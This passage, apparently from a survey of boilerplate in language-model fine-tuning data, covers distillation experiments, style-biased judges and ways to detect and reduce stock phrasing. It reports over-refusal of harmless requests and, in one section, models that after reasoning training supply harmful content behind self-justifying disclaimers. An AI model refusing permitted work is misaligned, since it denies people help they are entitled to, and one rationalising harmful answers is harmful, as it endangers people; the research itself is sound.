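Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran both tests in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of 4,618 correct mathematics solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

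| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| Replaced by solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |

Removing keywords such as "wait" and "but" lowered the score by 3.3 points, about a third of the gain, and even this drop may be noise. Removing only 20% of the keywords gave 62.3% and removing half gave 65.9%, so the loss did not grow with the number removed. One of the tests also has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points.

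Shuffling the steps eliminated the gain, although the solutions still contained the same phrases. After training on solutions with 67% of the steps deleted, the model used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its accuracy was lower. The shuffled and shortened solutions were incoherent, so training on them may have harmed the model as well as depriving it of something useful, but in either case the phrases were not enough to improve accuracy.

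In the "Okay" and "Chicken" experiment described earlier, by contrast, one opening word greatly affected accuracy. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn a procedure from the order of the steps and also associate that procedure with a particular word.

Hu, Lu and colleagues tested how much their distilled model depends on words such as "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "but" by preventing it from writing them. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, still three times the base model's score. The model expressed changes of direction in other ways, in one example by switching to Chinese. GPT-4o counted 4.4 attempts at a different approach per AIME 2024 answer, down from 7.9 without the ban. Banning a word as common as "but" would disrupt almost any prose, so some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with reasoning.

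Wrong solutions are useful for a similar reason. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems and separated them by whether the final answer was right. Across several models, training on the wrong ones retained 94.7% of the gain in mathematics:

$$\frac{A_{\text{wrong}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{right}} - A_{\text{before}}} = 0.947$$

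Here A is the accuracy before training, after training on wrong solutions, or after training on right ones. On the training problems themselves, the version of Qwen3-4B trained on wrong solutions got 34.6% right, 21.5 percentage points more than the base model, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers. Two larger models also improved on new problems after training only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight.

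Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn to organise knowledge they already have, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. But a solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly right, for example when its only mistake is an arithmetic slip near the end. *Shape of Thought* (2025), which also found gains from wrong solutions, gives this as one explanation. Its other explanation is that model-written solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what the student would write anyway. Human solutions became better training data when a language model paraphrased them. Familiar phrasing can therefore help a student learn, even if the phrases do not contain the procedure.

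Another check is to change the test problems. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues note that fine-tuned models can fail when the input changes, which raises the suspicion that they have learned only the expected format. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), in an edition that includes later models, tested variations of simple problems. Most distilled models with 32 or 70 billion parameters answered correctly 40% to 60% of the time, matching or beating DeepSeek-R1, while small distilled models stayed below 20%. As in Ren and colleagues' experiments, the benefit depended heavily on the strength of the model.

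### Judges that reward style

Fluent phrasing can hide missing competence only if the judge responds to style. To measure this, researchers can show a judge two answers with the same content in different styles. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) used a language model to rewrite answers, for example as concisely as possible or with a very small vocabulary. It instructed the model not to correct factual errors, so that rewriting would not make an answer more accurate.

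*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared human and model judges on 30 pairs of answers, each with one version in plain prose and one in Markdown, the notation that chat models use for headings, lists and bold type. The two human judges chose the Markdown version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Four of the five model judges chose Markdown about 74% to 97% of the time, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the humans did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as the humans.

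The 57% is based on only 60 human verdicts and could easily be wrong by ten points or more, so the smallest of these gaps is uncertain, though the largest is not. A developer who used one of these four judges to select demonstrations would tend to choose formatted answers even when their content was no better, and a model trained on those answers would learn the formatting.

Leaderboards that rank models by people's votes, such as Chatbot Arena, try to correct for this with style-controlled scoring. Each vote compares answers from two models, A and B. Ordinary scoring estimates a strength β for each model from the votes. Style-controlled scoring adds a term for the difference in style:

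$$\log\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Here, s measures a feature of the answer, such as its length or number of headings, and γ is the weight voters give it. With several features, each has its own weight. The same two models produce answers of different lengths for different requests, so the votes can be used to distinguish γ from the models' strengths.

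Suppose A wins 60% of the votes against B. The logarithm of the odds is about 0.41. If A's answers are longer by one unit and γ is 0.3, style accounts for 0.30 of this, leaving 0.11 for the difference in strength. If the answers were equally long, A's expected share of the votes would be only about 53%.

This correction covers only the features that someone has chosen to measure, so a count of words and headings would miss the authoritative tone that GPT-4 found in 98% of the imitation answers. The correction can also remove too much, because voters sometimes prefer a longer answer because it includes something useful. It does not check facts either, so a confident false answer can keep its high score if voters cannot tell that it is false. Only a test with known answers will reveal the error.

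### When "I cannot" hides an ability

Stock phrasing can also make a model look less capable than it is. In Kim and Kim's cracked-pipe example, neither copy of the model had learned any plumbing from the safety demonstrations, so the copy that only recommended a plumber was very probably as capable of explaining the repair as the copy that did.

A test score can hide the same thing. Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 questions and gets 56 of the other 70 right. If the test counts a refusal as an error, the model scores 56%. The refusals alone don't show whether the model could have answered those 30 questions. If the experimenter supplies the start of an answer to each one and the model gets 15 right, it could do at least 71% of the test. If it gets no more right than it would by guessing, "I cannot" was accurate.

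Copied refusals can improve a safety score in the same way. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models trained on more ChatGPT conversations produced less toxic output, because they had learned to refuse as ChatGPT did. This change is useful, but it isn't evidence that the models had lost the ability to write toxic text.

Before Ren and colleagues trained them on long mathematics solutions, the base models often gave short refusals to harmful requests. After the training, they gave harmful answers much more often. In a typical case, the model started with a warning, wrote that the information was for educational purposes, and then supplied it. Such self-justification rose from 6.3% of responses before the training to 67.3% after it. When the models were trained on the same mathematics answers without the long reasoning, the rate was 31.0%, and safety declined much less.

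The models could not have learned how to carry out a crime from mathematics problems, so whatever they knew about it must have come from earlier training. How much they knew is less certain, because a GPT-4.1 judge rated how harmful each answer was, which does not establish that the instructions would work. A fluent answer to a harmful request can be as wrong as the imitation model's account of reinforcement learning.

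## How are repeated phrases found in a dataset?

The most direct way to find a stock opening is to take the first few words of every answer and count how often each opening occurs. Standard data-cleaning tools look for whole examples that match, so they catch copied answers but usually miss different answers that start the same way. Other tools measure repeated grammar or overall variety, but most of these would give only a faint sign that every answer began with "Certainly!"

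### Counting the first words

To count openings, an auditor takes the first n words of each answer, ignores capitals and punctuation, and tallies the results. The choice of n affects which openings are counted as the same. With one word, "I cannot help with that" counts as the same opening as "I recommend the second option". With six, "Certainly! Here is a recipe for" and "Certainly! Here is a list of" count as different openings.

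Counting openings of several lengths shows where a shared phrase ends, because the count drops sharply after its last word. For example, if 6,200 of 10,000 answers start with "Certainly", 6,000 start with "Certainly! Here is a", and no five-word opening occurs more than 900 times, the stock phrase is four words long.

The collision probability described earlier, which here is the chance that two answers start the same way, can summarise the result in one number. It was 0.40 in the five-opener example. Its inverse, 2.5, is the number of equally common openers that would give the same probability.

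Counting phrases over the whole dataset can still miss a shortcut. In the version of Kim and Kim's data with "Thank you for asking!", the phrase opened every safety answer but only a fifth of all demonstrations. An auditor would have to count openings separately for different kinds of request to find the association.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) introduced a free software package that finds repeated phrases. The user picks a length from two to ten words, and the program lists every repeated string of that length and how many texts contain it. It searches whole texts, not just their openings, so the list also includes ordinary phrases such as "on the other hand".

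The package also calculates a self-repetition score. For each four-word sequence i in a text d, it counts the other texts that contain the sequence, N_i, and combines the counts:

$$\text{SRS}(d) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i N_i\Big)$$

The dataset's score is the average over its texts. If 6,000 of 10,000 answers began "Certainly! Here is a" and nothing else recurred, each of those answers would score log 6,000, or 8.7, and the dataset would score 5.2. A common opening can therefore raise the score a lot. But real answers also share many ordinary four-word sequences, and the score doesn't show which sequences raised it.

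### Exact copies

Deduplication means removing repeated text from a dataset. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), which covers general text rather than demonstrations, did much to establish its use for language models. In C4, a widely used web dataset, one 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred more than 60,000 times. Models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

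One of the study's two methods finds passages that match word for word. It joins all the documents into one long string, takes the text from each position to the end, and sorts these pieces alphabetically. In "banana", for example, "ana" and "anana" end up next to each other, which shows that "ana" occurs twice. The method then scans the sorted list for neighbours that begin with the same passage and deletes that passage from one of the documents.

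Lee and colleagues set the minimum match length at 50 tokens. In a dataset of single sentences from news sites, 90% of the texts were shorter than that, so the method could not have matched them even if they were identical. Stock openings and many refusals are also far too short. A minimum of five tokens would catch more of them, but it would also catch "at the end of the" and thousands of similar phrases, which the program would cut out of the middle of sentences.

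Other tools compare whole examples by converting each one into a hash, a short code that is the same only when the text is the same. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool for fine-tuning data. For demonstrations, it hashes the request and the answer together, so a thousand different requests with exactly the same refusal produce a thousand different hashes, and the tool keeps them all. This is reasonable for removing redundant examples, but it leaves the repeated answers in the dataset.

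An older filter came closer to finding openings, though that was not its purpose. The filter, used for a dataset of news articles called RealNews, computed a code from only the first 100 characters of each article and dropped any article whose code had already occurred. On demonstrations, it would miss "Certainly! Here is", which has only 18 characters. It would catch a long disclaimer such as "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs. However, I can provide you with", whatever came next.

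### Why near-duplicate matching misses openings

The second method that Lee and colleagues used finds texts that are almost the same, such as two flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates. It breaks each text into overlapping five-word sequences. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two texts combined:

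$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A 200-word answer contains 196 five-word sequences, if none repeats. Two such answers that share only their first ten words have six sequences in common, so their similarity is 6/(196 + 196 − 6), or 6/386. The table compares this with some other pairs.

| Pair of texts | Shared sequences | Different sequences in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 200-word answers with the same first three words | 0 | 392 | 0 |
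| Two 200-word answers with the same first ten words | 6 | 386 | 0.016 |
| Two 12-word refusals with the same first ten words | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| The same 12-word refusal after two different 50-word requests | 8 | 108 | 0.07 |

Common thresholds are between 0.8 and 0.9, so none of these pairs would count as duplicates. The method misses shared openings because the text after them lowers the similarity, as in the first two pairs. The score also depends heavily on which text the tool compares. The two refusals in the last pair would have a similarity of 1 on their own, but joining each one to its request lowers the score to 0.07.

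Comparing every pair in a dataset of 100,000 examples would take about five billion comparisons, so most tools use an approximation called MinHash. It turns each text's sequences into numbers and keeps a small selection of the lowest ones as a signature. The more sequences two texts share, the more of their signature values agree. The program divides each signature into r groups of b values and compares two texts further only if all the values in at least one group match. For texts with similarity s, the chance of this is

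$$P = 1 - (1 - s^b)^r$$

With the 2021 settings, b = 20 and r = 450, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.5% chance of being compared more closely. At 0.6, the similarity of the two short refusals, the chance is 1.6%. *FineWeb2* (2025), which prepares web text in many languages, used b = 8 and r = 14, which raises the chance to 21% for the refusals and lowers it to 92% for texts at 0.8. For the long answers with ten words in common, the chance is practically zero with both settings.

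Lee and colleagues then checked the candidates by edit similarity, which depends on how many tokens must change to turn one text into the other. The two refusals would be very unlikely to reach this check. If they did, and each word is one token, they would pass, because changing two of the 12 words gives a score of 0.83 and the threshold was 0.8.

### Deduplicating fine-tuning data

Recent tools apply these methods to fine-tuning data with different settings, so their thresholds are hard to compare. CuratorKIT splits text into three-character sequences and uses a threshold of 0.85. *TuneAhead* (2026) is meant to predict how well fine-tuning will work before the full training run. It joins each request to its answer and compares the sets of tokens, with a threshold such as 0.9.

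The duplicate ratio in *TuneAhead* is the share of all possible pairs that exceed the threshold. This can make repetition look rarer than it is. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples were copies of each other, they would make up 10% of the dataset but only about 1% of the pairs.

Approximate matching can flag many more texts as duplicates than exact matching does. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested both on 13,197 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Exact matching flagged 5.81% of the requests as duplicates, while approximate matching, using MinHash on three-word sequences, flagged 31.32%. These figures cover only users' requests, so they don't measure how repetitive the chatbots' answers were.

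Approximate matching can also delete too much. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset for fine-tuning image generators, avoided MinHash for its 5.6 million machine-written requests because requests with the same template can describe very different pictures. Its developers compared embeddings instead.

*ManufactuBERT* (2025) applied SemDeDup, a common version of this approach, to documents about manufacturing. SemDeDup computes an embedding for each document, groups the embeddings into clusters, and removes any document whose embedding is too close to another in the same cluster. Together with MinHash, it removed about 80% of the documents.

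Embeddings could help find refusals that say the same thing in different words. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "Unfortunately, I'm unable to assist" share no five-word sequence, but their embeddings should be close. Embeddings are less promising for finding repeated openings. A pancake recipe and a sorting program have very different meanings, and beginning both with "Certainly! Here is" would bring their embeddings only slightly closer. An auditor could embed just the first sentence of each answer, but a plain count would probably find fixed phrases with less computation.

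### Repeated grammar

Template detection can find repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ. Shaib and colleagues used it to trace OLMo's sentence patterns to its pre-training data. The program labels words with 36 parts of speech and lists the 100 most common sequences of a given length, from four to eight labels. It then finds the words in the text that match each sequence. Among the film-review summaries, the rarest sequence on the list occurred four times.

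For openings, this method would group "Certainly! Here is a recipe" with "Absolutely! Here is a list", although a word count would separate them. But the method would separate some phrases that a reader would group together, such as "Here is a recipe" and "Here are some recipes", because its labels distinguish singular from plural. The search covers whole texts, so an auditor would still have to check which templates occur at the start.

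Longer texts have more chances to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues measured the number of templates per word as well as the share of texts with at least one. A six-word template appeared in 99.1% of OLMo's outputs when it followed instructions to write textbook passages, blog posts and stories, and in 82.6% when it continued pieces of its pre-training text. But the instructed outputs were also longer, and the rates per word were much closer, at 0.014 and 0.012.

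These measurements cover only what a model wrote. For the fine-tuning data, the study checked how many of OLMo's templates also occurred there, but did not calculate how templated the demonstrations themselves were.

### Compression ratio

A faster way to measure repetition is to compress the dataset with an ordinary program such as gzip. The program replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its previous occurrence, so repetitive text takes up less space. The compression ratio is

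$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

A higher ratio means more repetition. Compressing the part-of-speech labels instead of the words gives a similar measure for grammar.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* calculated compression ratios for the instructions in five fine-tuning datasets. Because longer texts tend to compress better, it also calculated ratios that controlled for length.

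| Dataset | Compression ratio | Controlled for length |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Open Assistant | 2.89 | 2.37 |
| Alpaca | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 4.19 | 6.04 |

The two datasets with machine-written instructions, Alpaca and Unnatural Instructions, were the most repetitive on both measures. The study describes Open Assistant as remarkably diverse on every score, but for compression this is true only after correcting for length. Before that correction, Dolly and Super-NaturalInstructions both had lower ratios.

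None of these figures cover the answers. *CurLL* (2025), which presents a dataset written for models that learn in stages as children do, applied the measure to requests and answers together. The dataset's texts had ratios of about 2.8 to 3.2, compared with about 2.6 for English Wikipedia. In a combined ratio, however, varied requests can offset uniform answers.

Even on answers alone, a short repeated opening would barely change the compression ratio. If answers of 1,200 characters normally compress to 480, the ratio is 2.50. Adding the same three-word, 18-character opening to every answer would add about three characters to each one's compressed size, raising the ratio only to about 2.52. An auditor would have no reason to investigate such a small difference.

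### Diversity scores

Many developers care about repetition mainly because they want to choose a varied set of demonstrations from a larger pool. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dataset's diversity score predicts how well a model performs after fine-tuning on it. They drew 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each from a pool of about 396,000, using random sampling, several selection methods and deliberate duplication. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each dataset and had GPT-4 grade the models on two sets of requests. They later repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 25 datasets.

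Their own score, NovelSum, adds up how much each example differs from the others:

$$\text{NovelSum} = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{r_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_j}\;d_{ij}$$

Here d_ij is the distance between the embeddings of examples i and j. The rank r_ij is 1 if j is the nearest neighbour of i, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on, and closer neighbours get more weight. An exact copy has a distance of zero and gets the greatest weight, so it lowers the score. The density σ_j is higher when example j has many close neighbours in the full pool. It increases the distances in crowded areas such as mathematics and programming, where two examples can look alike but teach different things.

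The table shows how NovelSum and some of the 11 older measures correlated with performance. Each figure is the average of two standard correlation coefficients, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Measure | What it rewards | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Few repeated words within an example | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | A large distance from each example to its closest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
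| Facility location | A similar selected example for every example in the pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Cluster inertia | A wide spread within groups of examples | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Partition entropy | Even coverage of the pool's clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | Difference from close neighbours, adjusted for density | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, failed to detect repetition across examples. It is calculated within each example and then averaged, so copying an example doesn't change the score. Datasets made of one example repeated 10,000 times scored 0.887, higher than the 0.870 for random selections from the pool.

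Facility location has a different weakness, which is that it measures how well a selection covers the pool but not how far apart the selected examples are. On Qwen, the method that produced the best model chose widely spread examples, yet its dataset had the lowest facility-location score of the main selections.

The correlation of 0.97 probably overstates how well NovelSum works. Nearly half of the Llama datasets were a smaller number of examples copied many times, and a measure can do well on these just by detecting heavy duplication. Changing either of the score's two main settings also lowered the Llama correlation, in one case to 0.55. The Qwen result is a better test, and NovelSum still did much better than the other measures there.

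When Llama was fine-tuned on a duplicated dataset of 100 examples, each repeated 100 times, its combined performance score was −1.35, compared with 1.20 for random selections of 10,000 examples. Zero is the average of the models in the study. The duplicated dataset had only a hundredth as many distinct examples, so the drop does not measure the harm of repetition alone. It is even weaker evidence about repeated openings, because whole examples were repeated.

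### Varied requests can hide uniform answers

A diversity score calculated only from requests cannot detect uniform answers, because it does not change when the answers do. It would have been the same for every version of Kim and Kim's data, even though the form of the refusals greatly changed how many harmless requests the models refused. LIMA, which has deliberately varied requests and uniform answers, would also score as more diverse than it looks to someone who reads the answers.

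NovelSum uses at most 256 tokens of each example's text, so a long request could leave no room for the answer. Even if the whole answer fits, an opening of about five tokens makes up only 2% of a 256-token text. Yang and colleagues also removed examples shorter than 256 tokens before the study, because these were often poor and their embeddings were outliers. That would have excluded short requests with one-line refusals, which are likely to be among the most repetitive examples in a dataset.

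NovelSum can still be a good guide to choosing data. It measures variety in meaning, and that variety can be high even when every answer starts with the same word.

### Searching for refusals

Refusals need a different search because they can be worded in many ways. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts refusals from public datasets into 16 categories. Some categories cover requests a model should not fulfil, for example because they are illegal, invade privacy or infringe copyright. Others cover requests it cannot fulfil, because it lacks a skill, cannot produce images, or has no information about recent events.

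They began with a set of seed refusals, found by hand and with a language model in a small part of the data. The search then went through the following steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every example in the dataset.
2. Average the embeddings of the known refusals.
3. Find other examples close to that average and take the closest ones.
4. Have a language model check that they are refusals, and add those that pass.
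5. Repeat with the larger set, for a fixed number of rounds.

GPT-4o then suggested categories for each refusal, and one of eight people checked the suggestions. This produced 8,650 labelled cases, with answers averaging 377 characters.

The search works best for refusals that resemble the seeds. It adds the examples closest to the average, which tend to be typical refusals, so the average stays near where it started. The search may therefore miss unusual refusals and long, helpful answers that decline one part of a request. An average also summarises a varied group poorly, since the midpoint between "I can't see images" and "that would be illegal" may not resemble either. The only way to know how many refusals the search missed would be to label a large random sample by hand, which von Recum and colleagues considered infeasible.

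| Public dataset | Refusals collected |
|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 4,894 |
| OpenOrca | 1,315 |
| Natural Instructions | 1,182 |
| ShareGPT | 884 |
| Alpaca | 120 |
| Dolly | 27 |

These counts add up to 8,422, which leaves 228 of the labelled cases without a listed source. They also give little indication of how common refusals are in each dataset. The number of rounds and examples per round limited how many refusals the search could collect, and the datasets differ greatly in size. LMSYS-Chat-1M has about a million conversations, while Dolly has about 15,000 examples. Dividing each count by the size of its dataset would give at best a minimum refusal rate. Some developers of public datasets also filter out refusals before release.

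The researchers found several clusters of very similar refusals, and many that declined in one short sentence without giving a reason. In Kim and Kim's terms, these short refusals have a refusal statement and no rationale. The lack of a reason also made them hard to categorise. Four people independently labelled 501 varied cases, chosen to include unusual ones, and all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of them. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

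To make larger audits affordable, von Recum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of 104,000 machine-written refusals. It matched the majority human label 52.5% of the time, about as often as Mistral Large, the best language model they tried, at 52.1%. Random guessing would match about 8% of the time. They estimated that the classifier costs half a cent per thousand refusals, compared with about ten dollars for GPT-4o.

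At that price, a developer could sort every refusal in a large dataset by its apparent reason, though with many errors. But two refusals on privacy grounds may share every word or none, so to find stock phrases the developer would still have to count how often refusals in each category open with the same words.

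## Does removing, varying or down-weighting boilerplate help?

Changing the boilerplate in demonstrations can help, especially when a developer knows which phrase causes the problem. Removing the refusal statement made models answer more harmless questions, and varying it helped most of them. In Sokoban, giving the moves random names made models use the instructions. Developers can also leave the data unchanged and adjust how much each token counts during training, or train a finished model to avoid certain phrases. With all of these remedies, a phrase can disappear while the behaviour behind it continues.

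| Remedy | What it changes | What the developer needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and balancing | Which demonstrations the model trains on | The overused phrase |
| Rewriting or varying | The wording of the demonstrations | The phrase and something to replace it |
| Loss weighting | How much each token or example counts | A test that separates boilerplate from the rest |
| Training against phrases | The finished model's word choices | Human text for comparison |
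| Gradient projection | The directions in which training can move the model | A judgement about what the method finds |
| Inoculation prompting | The instruction that accompanies an unwanted trait | The examples that show the trait |

### Filtering and balancing

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that models generated most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data, and that the early rounds contained too many emojis and exclamation marks and had an overly apologetic tone. Meta identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and balanced the proportion of examples that contained them. It did not aim to remove them all, presumably because an apology is sometimes appropriate.

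Meta does not appear to have published a comparison with a model trained without this step. Its released 8-billion-parameter chat model refused far fewer harmless questions than the versions Kim and Kim trained. Balanced apologies may be one reason, but the models' training differed in many other ways.

Deleting examples can also make an opening rarer in the dataset without changing how consistently it follows a given type of request. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 harmful requests, all answered with "I'm sorry" as the opening, and 9,000 harmless ones, 900 of which have answers that open the same way. If a developer randomly deletes half of the apologetic examples in each group, apologies fall from 19% of the dataset to 10.5%, but every remaining harmful request is still answered with an apology. The model trains on that pairing half as often, which may help, since Kim and Kim found fewer false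 refusals with fewer examples of the fixed sentence. To make the pairing less consistent, the developer would have to rewrite some of the refusals so that they open differently.

Some newer recipes filter mainly for faults other than boilerplate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, describes filters that drop data with unsuitable licences, remove truncated answers, and check accuracy in areas such as code and mathematics. A complete and correct answer passes such checks however it begins. Each filtering phase removed at most 1% of most sources. The developers also used these filters on mid-training data, where "Okay" still opened most of the synthetic reasoning traces.

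According to *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi limited repetition by allowing at most eight answers per request in a final dataset of about 500,000 examples. The cap prevents a few requests from dominating the data, but all eight answers to a request can still start with the same words.

OpenAI's removal of creature words was more targeted, but the company also removed the reward that had favoured them, so the effect of the filtering alone is unknown.

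### Giving boilerplate less weight

A filter keeps or drops a whole demonstration, so using one to remove stock openings can also remove an excellent answer. Loss weighting lets a developer keep the answer and reduce the influence of the opening.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, developed a way to do this for agents that use software tools. Their demonstrations have fixed labels such as "Thought:" and "Action:", along with connecting phrases such as "Based on the user's request". Ye and colleagues wanted to separate this boilerplate from what they call reasoning tokens, which carry information specific to the task. They used a shuffle test:

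1. Take 1% of the demonstrations and randomly reassign the answers to different requests.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the mismatched pairs.
3. Give the original model and the copy the correctly matched demonstrations, and compare their losses on each answer token.

The change in loss for token y_t is

$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{shuffled}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

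If the loss falls or stays the same, the token counts as boilerplate. If it rises, the token counts as reasoning.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the example answer is "Here is the answer to your question. The capital is Paris." In the shuffled data, this answer might follow a request about boiling eggs. The table shows how the test would classify four of the answer's tokens, using invented probabilities.

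| Token | Original model | Copy trained on shuffled pairs | Change in loss | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Here" | 5% | 50% | −2.30 | Boilerplate |
| "question" | 60% | 95% | −0.46 | Boilerplate |
| "capital" | 40% | 5% | +2.08 | Reasoning |
| "Paris" | 90% | 30% | +1.10 | Reasoning |

The copy has learned that many answers start with "Here" and that the request is little help in predicting what comes later. But the result depends on the exact wording. If the answer read "The capital of France is Paris", both models could predict "Paris" from the preceding words, and the test might class it as boilerplate. Similarly, in one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the distinctive part of a tool's name counted as reasoning when the agent first chose the tool, but as boilerplate when the agent repeated the name on the next line.

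During the main fine-tuning, the method adds up the loss on the boilerplate tokens, L_b, and on the reasoning tokens, L_r, and gives more weight to the larger one:

$$w_r = \frac{e^{L_r/\tau}}{e^{L_b/\tau} + e^{L_r/\tau}}, \qquad w_b = 1 - w_r$$

τ controls how strongly the weights respond to the losses. With τ = 1, a boilerplate loss of 0.4 and a reasoning loss of 1.4, reasoning gets 73% of the weight and boilerplate 27%. If the model predicted the boilerplate worse than the reasoning, the boilerplate would get the larger weight, so the model can still learn the required format.

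Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on about 28,000 tool-use demonstrations and 93,000 ordinary conversations, and applied the weights only to the tool-use demonstrations. The table gives the average score on four tests of tool use. The hand-written rules recognised only the fixed formatting.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| Shuffle test, adaptive weights | 59.3 | 60.0 |
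| Shuffle test, fixed weights | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| Hand-written rules, adaptive weights | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Hand-written rules, fixed weights | 44.5 | 49.3 |

The gains are substantial but uneven. On Nexus, a test with unfamiliar tools, Llama-3-8B's score rose from 14.0 to 27.8 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 19.5 to 32.0. Nexus accounts for about half of Llama-3-8B's total gain and about two-thirds of Llama-3.1-8B's.

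Both models did worse with the hand-written rules than with ordinary SFT. Ye and colleagues point out that the rules left connecting phrases among the reasoning tokens. That would explain why the rules worked less well than the shuffle test, but not why they made the models worse. Down-weighting repeated text evidently does not help in itself.

Ye and colleagues warn that the method may fail when the boilerplate varies a lot. It could also fail on refusals, which they did not test. Suppose a chat model already begins 60% of its answers to harmful requests with "I'm sorry", and 20% of the shuffled answers begin that way. The copy would learn to give the phrase a probability of about 20% after any request. Its loss on the phrase in real refusals would rise, so the test would class the phrase as reasoning, and training could then emphasise words the developer wanted to weaken.

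*TailSFT* (2026) weights whole examples instead of individual tokens. It records the base model's average loss on each example before fine-tuning, compares this with the current loss during training, and drops a fraction of the examples that the model already fits. This may reduce wasted training on familiar answers, but stock openers like "Certainly!" keep their full weight in the loss for every example that remains.

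### Training against overused phrases

A developer can also start from a finished model and reduce the phrases it overuses. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, automated this for creative writing. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from story prompts and compared the frequency of each word or phrase p with its frequency in human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

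For Gemma-3-12B, the highest ratio was 85,513, for the name "Elara". The ratio is this high partly because the name is rare in human writing, so readers will not necessarily see "Elara" more often than a phrase with a lower ratio.

Their first remedy works while the model is generating text. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token, and samples again. The ban can be partial, so that "tapestry" still appears if a user asks for an essay on tapestries and no other word is nearly as likely. The sampler can remove every listed phrase, but going back so often slowed generation by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

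Their second remedy uses these interruptions as training data. If the story so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", "Elara" becomes the rejected next token, and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" become preferred alternatives. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

The first part raises each alternative's score above the rejected token's score until the lead is large enough. The second limits how far these scores can move from their original values, and the third keeps the scores of all other tokens close to theirs.

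The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B. For comparison, it includes direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Language models graded the writing. The variety score measures vocabulary and repeated word sequences, and is scaled so that the original model scores 100.

| Training | Fall in listed phrases | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
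| None | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0% |
| Antislop, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9% |
| Antislop, 4,000 phrases | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 | 56.5% |
| Antislop, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1% |

Antislop training removed most of the listed phrases and hardly changed the quality score. The MMLU score fell by about three points with the shortest list but not with the longest. The drop looks more like variation between runs than an effect of suppressing phrases. The training removed 89% of the listed phrases from Mistral-Small's output with no clear harm. Llama-3.3-70B was more easily damaged, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which reduced the listed phrases by 66%.

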